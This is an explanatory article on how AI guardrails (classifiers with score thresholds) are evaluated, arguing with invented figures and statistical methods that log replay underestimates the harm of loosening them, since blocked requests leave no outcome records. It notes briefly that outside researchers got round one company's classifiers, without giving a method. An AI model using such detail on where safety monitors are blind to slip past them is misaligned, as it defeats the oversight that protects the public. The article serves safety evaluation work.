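# Why replaying logs underestimates the risks of loosening an AI guardrail

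## What is a log replay, and what changes when a guardrail is loosened?

A guardrail is an automated rule that blocks or reroutes some requests to an AI system or some of its answers. Companies that offer large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants, use guardrails to withhold help with dangerous work such as making weapons or breaking into computers. Guardrails also block many harmless requests, so developers often want to loosen them, but first want to estimate the extra harm this would cause. An easy way to do so is log replay, which means applying a new rule or model to recorded requests to predict the effects of deploying it. Log replay tends to underestimate the harm from a looser guardrail because the log shows only what followed from requests the old guardrail allowed, and the looser one would also allow requests that the old one blocked.

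### How a guardrail works

A typical guardrail combines a classifier with a threshold. The classifier is an AI model, usually much smaller than the one it protects, that scores a request or an answer. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's content-checking models for developers, describes scores between 0 and 1 in each of several categories. A higher score indicates greater confidence that the content belongs in that category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and about 0.001 for harassment.

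The threshold is the score at which the guardrail acts, and choosing it is a policy decision. OpenAI returns a yes-or-no flag along with the scores, but advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own rules, not as an automatic decision to block. The same score can lead to a refusal in one product and no action in another.

Guardrails also differ in what they do when content scores above the threshold. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three options for customers of Amazon's cloud service: block the content, mask sensitive details in it, or use a "detect" mode that reports what the guardrail found but takes no action. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, when a classifier stops a cybersecurity request to the model Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets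 an answer, but from a less capable model that is less useful to an attacker.

Larger systems chain classifiers together to save money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic guardrail against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A check that uses very little compute runs on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more. A weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the exchange may continue. For several of the classifiers they tested, the researchers set the threshold where the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. This is a small log replay, and it works well because refusals are easy to count.

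### Why developers loosen guardrails

A low threshold affects people with harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are likely benign, a practice it calls a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In June 2026, after outside researchers found a way around the existing classifiers, the company added one that flags harmless coding and debugging requests even more often. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected this to frustrate legitimate users. It narrowed that block in August 2026, so how much risk a looser rule adds is a current question.

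Even a narrow guardrail turns away many people when traffic is heavy. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the weapons guardrail refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries, or 3,800 in every million. The later version that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of traffic over a month, or 500 in every million.

A developer can loosen a guardrail by raising the threshold without changing the classifier, or by retraining the classifier to give lower scores to requests that the developer now considers acceptable. Either way, the requests that the old rule blocks and the new rule would allow make up the newly allowed band. When only the threshold moves, the band is a single range of scores. With a retrained classifier, the band can be less neatly defined, and the classifier may also start to block a few requests that used to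 pass. As long as people keep sending the same requests, all of the benefit and added harm from a higher threshold come from the band.

### What a log holds, and two ways to replay it

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, "such as classifier outputs", and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Some customers can get approval to exclude their content, so the logs may not cover all traffic. Companies can also keep the text and the scores for different periods. According to its help page *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for up to two years and classification scores for up to seven when its systems flag a consumer chat as violating its usage policy. Once the text is deleted, a developer can still test a new threshold on the old scores, but cannot run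 a retrained classifier on the request or ask a person to read it.

Most harm happens outside the logged conversation. If someone uses an answer to defraud a stranger, the fraud appears in the developer's records only if a complaint or investigation traces it to the conversation and someone adds that finding to the log.

One kind of replay re-scores the logged requests under the new rule and compares the decisions with those made under the old one. If only the threshold moves, the developer just counts the stored scores on either side of the new cut-off. If the classifier has been retrained, each request has to go through the new version, because a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in both versions. OpenAI warns that policies built on its scores may need to be recalibrated as it upgrades the underlying model. Re-scoring gives an exact count of how many more logged requests would pass,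 but not a count of harms. It can also show which topics those requests concern and which users sent them.

Payment companies offer merchants a similar replay for fraud rules, but it can't show how blocked payments would have turned out. When a Stripe merchant proposes a rule that would allow certain payments, Stripe searches past payments for matches and reports the "Overrides", meaning payments that its fraud system blocked and the proposed rule would let through. These correspond to the newly allowed band. Stripe tells merchants that they have "no way of knowing" which of the blocked charges would have been fraudulent, and that they need to go through the list themselves. Checkout.com's *Upgrade to Pro* (2026), the guide to a rival product, likewise says that merchants cannot view a payment's projected outcome under the new rule if the original payment was declined.

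Checkout.com's tool also recalculates what the merchant's current rule would have decided, instead of reading past decisions from the record, because the merchant may have changed the rule several times during the period. The same precaution applies to AI logs, whose decisions all come from a single "old rule" only if the developer didn't change the guardrail during the period the log covers.

A silent trial is similar to re-scoring, but it runs the new rule on live traffic, without enforcing it, while the old rule stays in force. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their figure of 0.05% from such a trial, which ran from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and the detect mode in AWS's product serves the same purpose. Silent trials are slower than replays, which give a result as soon as they have run. Checkout.com puts the wait for data at 24 hours to three months. But silent trials use current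 traffic, which can change even simple counts. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues had set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. For a looser rule, though, a silent trial has the same limitation as a replay, because the old rule still blocks the requests that the new one would allow, and nobody sees what they would have led to.

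The other kind of replay regenerates answers. The developer cuts a logged conversation off after one of the user's messages, keeps everything up to that point (the conversation prefix) fixed, and has a model write a new answer. A grader, often another AI model, then labels each new answer as acceptable or not, and the share of unacceptable answers is the forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use this method at OpenAI to forecast how an unreleased model will behave.

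Regeneration can also supply answers missing from a guardrail's log. When the guardrail stops a request before the model replies, the log has no answer, or only one from a weaker model. The developer can generate the missing answer offline without sending it to anyone, and so count the bad answers in the band directly, which re-scoring can't do. This count still doesn't measure harm, because many people who receive a dangerous answer will do nothing with it, while a few may do a great deal of harm.

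### An invented example

Suppose a developer logs 1,000,000 requests in a month. The old rule blocks every request that scores 0.5 or more, and the developer is considering a new rule that would block only those scoring 0.7 or more. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Classifier score | Requests | Old rule | New rule | Harmful outcomes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 960,000 | allows | allows | 96 |
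| From 0.5 to just under 0.7 | 30,000 | blocks | allows | no record |
| 0.7 or higher | 10,000 | blocks | blocks | no record |

This guardrail blocks 4% of traffic, far more than the weapons guardrail that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The middle row is the newly allowed band. A harmful outcome here is an event in the world, such as a fraud, that the developer has traced back to an answer. For simplicity, we assume the developer finds every such event.

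Re-scoring the log gives exact counts for that month's traffic. Under the new rule, 30,000 more requests would have passed, reducing the number blocked from 40,000 to 10,000.

The harm takes another step. The harm rate is the share of allowed requests that lead to a harmful outcome, and in this log it is 96 out of 960,000, or 1 in 10,000. A naive replay applies that rate to the band:

30,000 × (96 / 960,000) = 3

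The forecast is 3 more harmful outcomes a month, for a total of 99. Based on that forecast, the looser rule looks well worth adopting, since 30,000 requests would get a proper answer with only 3 additional harms.

Applied to the 10,000 requests with the highest scores, the same arithmetic predicts 1 harmful outcome, so switching the guardrail off altogether would add only 4 a month to the existing 96. A developer who believed that would have had little reason to build the guardrail. The calculation goes wrong because it ignores the scores. It treats a request at 0.69 the same as a request at 0.01, although the old rule blocked one and allowed the other because their scores differed.

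The forecast of 3 depends on three assumptions. The first is that requests in the newly allowed band are, on average, as harmless as those the old rule already allowed. The second is that conversations would have gone the same way if the guardrail had allowed those requests. The third is that the same people would ask the same things under the new rule as under the old one.

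## Why do logs not show the harm in blocked requests?

The developer can't tell from the log whether the newly allowed requests are as harmless as the rest, because the old rule blocked them, so the log doesn't record what they would have led to. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as "led to fraud" or "did not lead to fraud", and labels are selective when only some decisions produce one.

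### From bail to guardrails

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem*. One of their examples is bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. The court finds out whether the defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge releases him or her.

Judges make millions of bail decisions a year, as Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) note in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, so there are many records for testing whether an algorithm could decide better. But the judges' own choices determined which outcomes were recorded. When an algorithm recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, the records don't show what that person would have done if released. The outcomes of released defendants can't simply be used to estimate this, because if judges have any skill, they jail the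 people who are more likely to flee or reoffend. The failure rate among the people they release is then lower than it would be among the people they jail if those people were released.

A guardrail creates the same gap. Allowing a request is like releasing a defendant, and a harmful outcome is like a missed hearing or a new crime. The log of a guardrail with a fixed threshold is worse than the court's in one respect, because the guardrail blocks every request that scores above the threshold and the log has no outcomes for them. Judges differ, so the court's records may include released defendants who resemble those other judges would jail.

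*SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to detect payment fraud. All 16,140 transactions in its test set, 813 of them fraudulent, had already passed the company's earlier checks. The test can show how well the system catches fraud that those checks miss, but not what would happen if the company relaxed the checks and relied on the system instead.

### What the log settles and what it leaves open

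Under the new rule, the total harm has two parts:

total harm = (allowed requests × their harm rate) + (band requests × their harm rate)

"Allowed requests" here means those that the old rule already allowed. In the invented example, with *r* for the unknown harm rate in the band, this becomes:

total harm = 960,000 × (1 / 10,000) + 30,000 × *r* = 96 + 30,000*r*

From the log, we know that the first term is 96 and that the band contains 30,000 requests, but the log has no information about *r*. Since *r* is a share of requests, it is between 0 and 1, so the total is between 96 and 30,096. The economist Charles Manski set out this kind of reasoning in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). If an outcome can only take values within known limits, its average has limits too, even when many of the outcomes are missing.

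Both ends of that range are implausible. The low end, 96, would mean that the guardrail has never stopped a harmful request in the band, and the high end, 30,096, would mean that every person it turned away was about to do harm. But the developer can't rule out any figure in between without information or assumptions from outside the log.

Ten more months of records would make the estimate of the 1 in 10,000 rate more precise but add no information about *r*. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) illustrates this with a population in which only a quarter of the outcomes are visible. Half of the visible outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so a predictor that always answers 0 does as well on them as one that always answers 1. If all the hidden outcomes are 0, the predictor that always answers 0 is wrong in one case in eight. If they are all 1, it is wrong in seven cases in eight. The visible records are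 the same in both situations, however many are collected.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) shows that, without further information, the width of the range is proportional to the share of cases that the existing system refused and the proposed one would accept. In the example, that share is 3% of all requests. Recorded harms come to only about 0.01% of requests, so unrecorded harms among that 3% could far outnumber them. The same uncertainty would be tolerable if harm were common.

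### Why the band is worse than the allowed traffic

One reason to expect more harm in the band is that the classifier's score tracks risk, at least roughly. The developer can check this on the allowed requests by sorting the 96 recorded harms by score. Suppose the result looks like this:

| Classifier score | Requests | Harmful outcomes | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 800,000 | 16 | 1 in 50,000 |
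| From 0.2 to just under 0.4 | 120,000 | 40 | 1 in 3,000 |
| From 0.4 to just under 0.5 | 40,000 | 40 | 1 in 1,000 |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.7 (the band) | 30,000 | no record | unknown |

The average of 1 in 10,000 comes mostly from the many requests with very low scores, which have little in common with those in the band. Using the rate just below the threshold, 1 in 1,000, gives a more sensible forecast of 30 extra harms instead of 3. That is probably still too low. The harm rate rises with the score all the way up to 0.5, and there is no reason to expect it to level off there, because 0.5 is just the threshold the developer chose.

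Suppose the true rate in the band is 1 in 200. The looser rule then adds 150 harmful outcomes a month, raising the total from 96 to 246. Allowed requests grow by about 3%, while harmful outcomes grow by more than 150%. The naive replay underestimated the added harmful outcomes by a factor of 50, and the more careful one by a factor of 5.

To reach 150 by extending the trend in the table, the developer would have had to assume a shape for the curve above 0.5, and scores don't track risk evenly enough to make that safe. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter called Jev on several public collections of harmful requests. Requests from AdvBench scored much higher on average than the unsafe requests from XSTest. The mix of harmful requests above a threshold may therefore differ from the mix below it, and the harm rate may jump or flatten where the mix changes.

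The other reason to expect more harm is that a decision to block may depend on signals that the log doesn't record. A judge sees how a defendant behaves in court, which the case file may not mention. Similarly, a guardrail may use earlier warnings on an account or a flag from a separate abuse-detection system. For example, suppose two users send the same question about bypassing a login page. The guardrail allows it from the user with a clean record but blocks it from the user with several warnings. If the log includes the wording but not the warnings, the two requests look identical, and the developer concludes that the blocked one was probably harmless too.

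*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) states that, in general, an analyst can correct for the selection if they have every signal that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if each kind of case had some chance of acceptance. If some of those signals are missing, the correction fails. Rereading the conversation may not recover them. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) argues that identical transcripts can call for different safety decisions when the text doesn't include the rules on what a user may do.

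Developers can do more about missing signals than courts can. D'Amour points out that the inputs to an automated system are usually known exactly, whereas human decision-makers may rely on "intangibles" that nobody writes down. A developer could log every signal the guardrail uses. This would solve the problem with the two login questions, but the log would still be just as empty above the threshold.

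Payment companies can let some blocked payments through to see how many are fraudulent, but this costs money. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, proposes a statistical estimate instead. Its best-performing method matches each blocked payment with the ten allowed payments closest to it in predicted fraud risk, then uses the fraud rate among those as the estimate. Tocker tested it on public credit-card data, where the true fraud rate is known, by treating the 100 payments with the highest scores as if a rule had blocked them. The estimates missed the true rate by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 for the worst method tested.

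Errors of that size may be acceptable when a large share of the blocked payments are fraudulent. But across 30,000 requests, an error of 3.3 percentage points is nearly 1,000 harmful outcomes, far more than the 150 the developer is trying to detect. The threshold also limits the matching, because the closest allowed neighbors of a request that scores 0.69 all score just under 0.5. In the example, this method would therefore give roughly the same estimate as applying the rate just below the threshold, which is 30 extra harms.

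Mansouri more cautiously states how much the hidden cases could differ from the visible ones, then calculates the range that follows. The limit applies to the odds of a bad outcome, which for rare events are almost the same as the rate. Suppose the developer assumes that the odds of harm in the band are within a factor of ten of the odds just below the threshold. The looser rule would then add between 3 and 297 harms. That range includes the true figure and is far narrower than 0 to 30,000, but the factor of ten is a judgment that can't be derived from the log. Mansouri's own method also compares hidden and visible cases with the same recorded characteristics. With a fixed threshold, no visible cases have a score of 0.6, so the developer has to compare hidden cases above the threshold with visible cases below it.

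Retraining the classifier on the logged outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) construct a case in which a threshold accepts only a tenth of the population. A model trained on that tenth ends up as far from the model trained on everyone as the permitted settings allow, even though nobody's behavior has changed. A developer who retrains this way may get a looser rule that is badly wrong about the band, and can't detect the mistake from the same log.

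### Why a stricter rule is easier to evaluate

This problem arises when a developer loosens the rule. To estimate the effect of tightening it, the developer can use the log, because the old rule allowed all the requests that the stricter rule would newly block, and the developer saw what followed. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would block the 40,000 requests in the third row of the table, which led to 40 harmful outcomes. Recorded harmful outcomes would fall from 96 to 56, but the stricter rule would also block 39,960 requests that did no harm.

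D'Amour encountered this asymmetry as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether an algorithm could improve on its loan officers. When the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could check the repayment record to see which was right. But it had no repayment records for loans the officers had refused, so it couldn't check whether the algorithm would have been right to approve them.

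*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a scoring system that recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. In 943 of the cases, the judge decided without seeing the recommendation. The system was stricter than the judge in 195 of these, and the researchers could see how those defendants behaved after release without a deposit. In the 89 cases where the system was more lenient, the judge had imposed cash bail, so the researchers couldn't see how the defendants would have behaved without it. They calculated the best and worst possible results for those 89 cases and could still conclude that the system on its own would have predicted missed court dates and new violent crime less accurately than the judge. Such bounds can settle a question about bail because missed hearings and new arrests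 are fairly common. When harm is as rare as 1 in 10,000, the same calculation gives a range of 96 to 30,096.

Replaying a log can only evaluate a stricter rule if people would have behaved the same way under it. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) simulates tougher moderation of Twitter by deleting posts above various toxicity scores from a collection of real ones, and openly sets aside how users might react. There is some evidence that users don't always react. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods. In the second, the site hid content from the newsfeed if it scored 0.70 or more for toxicity, and users' behavior changed little. But such filtering is hard for users to notice, whereas someone refused by a chatbot notices at once and can rephrase the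 request, so the actual drop may differ from the calculated drop from 96 to 56.

When a retrained classifier blocks some requests the old one allowed and allows some the old one blocked, the log includes the harm it would have prevented but not the harm it would have added. This alone biases comparisons of the two classifiers on logged outcomes in favor of the new one.

### Borrowing from a more lenient decision-maker

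Lakkaraju and colleagues use the asymmetry in a method called contraction. It starts from the records of the most lenient judge and estimates what would have happened if an algorithm had made that judge stricter.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter colleague releases 80. A researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the 10 that the algorithm rates as riskiest. The remaining 80 were all released, so the court knows how each of them behaved, and the researcher doesn't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. If fewer of these 80 missed their hearings than of the 80 the stricter judge released, the algorithm is better than the stricter judge at choosing whom to jail. The comparison is fair as long as both judges see similar defendants, which is roughly true where courts assign cases at random.

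For a guardrail, another product, region or period in which the developer used a looser rule could serve as the lenient judge. Suppose the company in the example also runs a product with a threshold of 0.6. Of the 30,000 requests in the band, 20,000 score below 0.6, and in the looser product 1 in 400 such requests led to harm. If the same rate holds in the main product, those 20,000 requests would cause 50 harms, and the possible total would narrow from 96–30,096 to 146–10,146.

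Contraction only covers cases that the most lenient decision-maker allowed. It gives no information about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, or about the 10,000 requests that score from 0.6 to just under 0.7. Those cases matter most. If the whole band would cause 150 harms and the lower two-thirds of requests account for 50, the remaining 10,000 requests account for 100, a rate of 1 in 100.

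*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling in missing outcomes where human experts consistently agree, by treating their agreement as evidence that they are right. This is reasonable when doctors or judges reach the same view independently. It doesn't work for a guardrail, because a classifier that repeatedly gives the same text the same score adds no new evidence that the score is right. Treating everything it blocks as harmful would also ignore any deliberate safety margin, such as Anthropic's.

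Statisticians have since improved on contraction. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive bounds from the records of two decision systems when cases go to one or the other at random. D'Amour explains that these bounds are tighter than those from the more lenient system alone. With human judges, some uncertainty remains because nobody can rerun a judge on an old case to see whether the judge would have agreed with a colleague. But a developer can rerun two guardrails on the same requests and establish exactly where they differ.

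Random assignment is harder to reproduce. People choose their products, so a looser tool for professional programmers will have different users from a general chatbot, and a request that scores 0.55 may be routine in one and suspicious in the other. Regions differ in language, law and how easily victims can report fraud. An earlier period has many of the same users, but the model behind the guardrail may have improved since then, and a better answer to the same question can do more damage. The records may also have been deleted, since OpenAI's default of 30 days would leave none from a rule that was in force last year.

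## Can importance weighting correct the estimate?

Importance weighting is a standard statistical correction for logs in which some decisions are too rare. It weights each logged case by how much more likely its action is under the new rule than under the old one. Unlike a comparison with a looser product, it needs only the developer's own log. It can remove the bias from a log replay, but only if the old rule sometimes allowed the kinds of requests that the new rule would allow. A guardrail with a fixed threshold always blocks the requests that only the looser rule would allow, and weighting its log gives an even lower estimate of harm than the naive replay does.

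### How the weights work

Pollsters use a similar correction. If a poll reached half as many young people as it should have, the pollster counts each young respondent twice. A guardrail's log has too few allowed requests of certain kinds, so the analyst counts each of those more than once.

Researchers call this kind of estimate off-policy evaluation, where a policy is any rule for choosing actions. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the basic formula, the inverse propensity score estimator. For a log of *n* requests:

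estimated harm per request = (1/*n*) × sum of [*p*new(*a* | *x*) / *p*old(*a* | *x*)] × *h*

Here *x* is a request, *a* is the action the old rule took (allow or block), and *h* is 1 if harm followed and 0 otherwise. *p*new and *p*old are the probabilities that the new and old rules would take action *a* on request *x*. For an allowed request, *p*old is the release probability, which statisticians call the propensity. Multiplying the result by *n* gives the monthly total.

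With overlap, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many possible logs. To see why, take a single request and write *h*(*x*, *a*) for the average harm that follows action *a*. Averaged over what the old rule might have done, the request contributes:

sum over *a* of *p*old(*a* | *x*) × [*p*new(*a* | *x*) / *p*old(*a* | *x*)] × *h*(*x*, *a*) = sum over *a* of *p*new(*a* | *x*) × *h*(*x*, *a*)

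The old rule's probabilities cancel, which leaves the expected harm under the new rule.

Importance weighting needs no model of what people do with the answers they get. Plain replay does, as Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) explain in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*. Replay works when the analyst knows every step between the changed component and the result of interest, so it can count the requests a looser guardrail would allow but not the harms that follow.

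The cancellation fails if *p*old is zero for an action that the new rule may take. Overlap is the condition that this never happens, and a log that violates it has deficient support. In the invented example, requests that score 0.7 or more don't violate overlap, because both rules block them.

### What weighting does with a fixed threshold

Suppose that a blocked request causes no harm. Below 0.5, both rules allow every request, so each has a weight of 1 and together they contribute the 96 recorded harms. At 0.7 and above, both rules block every request, so the weight is again 1 and the harm is zero. In the newly allowed band, the logged action is always "block", which the new rule would never choose, so the weight is 0. The total is 96, the same as under the old rule, so the weighted estimate of the added harm is zero, compared with 3 in the naive replay.

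The developer sees no error, because the calculation would divide by zero only for an allowed request in the band, and the log has none.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, work out the size of the error. The proof repeats the cancellation above, except that the actions the old rule never took are missing from the sum. On average, the estimate therefore differs from the truth by minus the expected outcome of those actions. For the guardrail:

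average estimate − true total = −30,000*r*

where *r* is the harm rate in the band. At the rate of 1 in 200 that we assumed earlier, the error is −150, and the estimate is 96 when the true total is 246. Harm can't be negative, so the error can only be downward, and a longer log doesn't reduce it.

The same flaw is less dangerous in the usual applications of this method, such as choosing which product to recommend. There the outcome is a reward, and zero is often the worst possible score. Weighting assigns zero to any product that the old system never showed, so the analyst errs on the side of caution. When the outcome is harm, zero is the best possible score, and requests that the old rule never allowed look perfectly safe. In one experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, which made zero the best score, and the rules that a computer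 learned by plain weighting became much worse.

The weights can also be used to check for full overlap without any outcome data. They average 1 if overlap is full, apart from random variation, and otherwise fall short of 1 by the share of the new rule's decisions that the old rule would never have made. In the example, 970,000 requests have a weight of 1 and the 30,000 in the band have a weight of 0, so the average is 0.97.

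This warning disappears in a common variant, the self-normalised estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests. This usually makes the result more stable. Here it gives 96 / 0.97, or about 99. The increase does not correct the estimate, since it amounts to giving the band the average harm rate of all the other requests. The naive replay also forecast 99 because it did nearly the same thing. Bottou and colleagues warn that dividing by the sum of the weights "would give erroneous results" when the old system left some possibilities poorly explored.

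### What a small random release changes

Now suppose that the old rule had allowed a random 2% of the band. The developer would have the following log, if the number of harms happened to match the average:

| Requests | Number | Old rule's probability of this action | New rule's probability | Weight | Recorded harms | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5, allowed | 960,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96 | 96 |
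| Band, allowed | 600 | 0.02 | 1 | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Band, blocked | 29,400 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 or higher, blocked | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each released request represents 50 similar requests, so the 3 harms count as 150 and the total is 246, which matches the true figure. The weights again average 1. One more or one fewer harm among the 600 released requests would have changed the forecast by 50, so the developer has to decide how large the released share must be before relying on the forecast.

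Weighting has worked on a problem much like this one. In Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a threshold called a reserve determined which ads appeared prominently and which moved to the side of the page. Bottou and colleagues multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks. They then used weighting to estimate the effects of lower and higher reserves. Meanwhile, a second group of pages ran with reserves about 18% lower, and the estimates closely matched the measurements from those pages. Randomizing the reserves slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

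The Bing estimates became much less certain for reserves outside the range the researchers had tried. A guardrail is a harder case because harm, at 1 request in 10,000, is much rarer than ad clicks, and a badly placed ad does little damage.

The developer also has to record the release probability at the time of each decision. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, compared recorded probabilities with estimated ones on artificial logs built from five datasets, including two marketing trials. With the exact probabilities, plain weighting was off by more than 10% in 6.3% of the settings. With probabilities estimated by a statistical model, that share rose to between 37% and 63%, depending on the model. Li's probabilities were unusually hard to estimate, so the figures for estimated probabilities are pessimistic.

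A guardrail's developer sets the release probability and so knows it, but a second filter could change it unnoticed. If that filter stopped half of the released requests at random, the true release probability would be 1% rather than 2%. The log would then contain 1.5 harms from the band on average, and multiplying by 50 would give 75 instead of 150.

### Large weights

When a few cases have large weights, the estimate depends heavily on what happened in those cases. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give roughly the same precision:

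effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights of the 960,600 allowed requests in the table sum to 990,000 and their squares sum to 2,460,000, so the effective sample size is about 398,000. The whole reduction comes from the 600 released requests, which make up less than 0.1% of the total.

The effective sample size of 398,000 describes the traffic as a whole. The estimate for the band still depends on 600 requests and 3 harms. A developer who compares logs on effective sample size alone can also choose the wrong one. Without the random release, all 960,000 allowed requests have a weight of 1 and the effective sample size is 960,000, the highest possible, although the log contains no information about harm in the band.

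Li found that effective sample size helps rank different logging arrangements by how far weighting is likely to miss. It was much weaker at telling which of several proposed rules a single log can evaluate reliably, which is what a developer with only one log needs to know. Within one log, the ranking pointed in the right direction only 58% of the time. All of Li's logs gave every action at least a 2% chance, so no weight exceeded 50, as in the table. Even so, in the arrangements with the least random variation in past decisions, weighting missed by more than 10% in 32% of settings when those decisions were unrelated to the proposed rule, and in 8% when both came from the same score.

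Analysts often clip large weights. Bottou and colleagues do this by counting any case as zero if its weight reaches a chosen limit. This makes the estimate steadier but leaves out some of the outcome. They calculate that the missing part is at most *M* × (1 − average clipped weight), where *M* is the worst outcome per request.

Clipping works poorly on a guardrail log. The researchers got good results by setting the limit at the fifth-largest weight in the data. In the example, all 600 released requests tie at 50, so that limit would discard them all. The estimate would fall back to 96. Since the average clipped weight would be 0.97 and *M* is 1, the estimate could be missing up to 0.03 harms per request, or 30,000 in all. The range would be 96 to 30,096, the same as with no random release.

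Their method does separate two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from having too few cases, and it shrinks as the developer collects more cases in the same way. In the fixed-threshold log, it amounts to roughly 20 harms on either side of the 96. The other comes from never having tried certain actions, and it amounts to 30,000 harms. The developer can reduce it only by changing what the guardrail allows.

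### Adding a model of harm

Another response is to combine weighting with a model that predicts the harm from each request. Dudík and colleagues study the doubly robust estimator, which adds up the following over all requests:

predicted harm under the new rule + weight × (recorded harm − predicted harm for the logged action)

The prediction is a baseline, and the second term corrects it wherever the log has relevant outcomes. The name refers to the two ways the bias can disappear. The bias depends on the product of the error in the predictions and the error in the recorded probabilities, so it is zero if either error is zero.

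Suppose the developer's model gives every request in the band the rate just below the threshold, 1 in 1,000. It then predicts 30 harms in the band, including 0.6 among the 600 requests in the 2% random release, but the log records 3 harms among those 600. Multiplying the difference of 2.4 by 50 gives 120, and adding that to the model's 30 gives 150, so the random release fully corrects the model's fivefold underestimate.

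With the fixed threshold, the log has no allowed requests in the band that could correct the model's estimate. The estimate stays at 30 for the band and 126 in total, the same as extrapolating from the scores below 0.5. The doubly robust formula still works as designed for the allowed traffic, but in the band it depends on the model alone. Sachdeva and colleagues state that the method has no safeguard against a wrong model where support is missing. When they weakened the model by hiding some of its inputs, in experiments on image recognition and credit-card data, the rules learned with its help became substantially less accurate.

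Where overlap holds, the model partly protects against errors in the probabilities. In Li's tests, guessing the probabilities multiplied the typical error of plain weighting by between 1.9 and 4.9 but hardly changed that of the doubly robust estimator. The model does less to reduce random error when harm is rare, because even a perfect model can predict only the chance of harm, and whether harm occurs is partly luck. If every request in the band has the same 1 in 200 chance of causing harm, the variance formulas in Dudík and colleagues imply that a perfect model would remove only about 0.5% of the variance that comes from the band. It would help more if it could pick out a few very dangerous requests among many harmless ones.

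### Learning from requests near the threshold

A fixed threshold does allow one useful comparison. If the threshold is 0.5, the guardrail allows a request that scores 0.499 and blocks one that scores 0.501, even though the two are almost the same. Social scientists use such cut-offs to estimate the effects of scholarships or benefits, a method called regression discontinuity.

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to automated rules with many inputs. For each logged case, the method calculates how often the old rule would have taken an action among very similar cases. Near the boundary, that share lies between 0 and 1 even though the rule involves no chance. The method then compares outcomes on both sides of the boundary and treats the difference as the effect of the action.

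They applied it to Mercari, an online marketplace that offered coupons to customers whose predicted response was in the top 80%. A plain comparison suggested that coupons reduced spending, because the company had tended to offer them to people who buy little. But among customers near the cut-off, each extra dollar of coupon cost brought in an estimated $80 to $134 of purchases, depending on how widely the researchers defined "near", and Mercari needed only $10 to break even. The narrowest definition covered 2,758 of 89,486 customers and gave a very imprecise estimate.

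For the guardrail, the comparison shows how often allowing a request that scores almost exactly 0.5 leads to harm. The rate might be 1 in 1,000 or somewhat more, and it would be a fair basis for moving the threshold to 0.51. But the comparison works only if the requests just above and just below the threshold are alike, and they may not be if people reword blocked requests until they pass.

To evaluate a threshold of 0.7, the developer needs a much stronger assumption, that an action has the same effect in every case. Under that assumption, Narita and colleagues can evaluate any new rule. Without it, they say, the result applies only at the boundary and supports only a slight change in the threshold. Assuming a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 throughout the band, their method would forecast 30 extra harms. But the developer's records already show that the effect isn't constant, because the harm rate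 rises with the score. The requests just below 0.7 are the furthest from any evidence and probably the most dangerous.

### Research on rules that leave nothing to chance

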